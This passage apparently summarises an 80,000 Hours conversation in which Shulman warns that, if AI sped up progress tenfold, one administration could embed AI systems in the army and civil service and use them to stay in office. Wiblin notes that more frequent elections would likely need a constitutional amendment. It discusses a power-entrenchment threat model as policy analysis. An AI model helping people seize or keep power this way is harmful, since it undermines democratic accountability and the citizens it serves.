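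Even a democracy may have little time to correct a mistake. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of progress. Before the next election, one administration could write the rules for AI systems, put them into the army and the civil service, and use them to stay in office. Shulman suggested to 80,000 Hours that countries might hold elections more often while technology is changing this fast. Wiblin replied that in the United States this would probably require a constitutional amendment.
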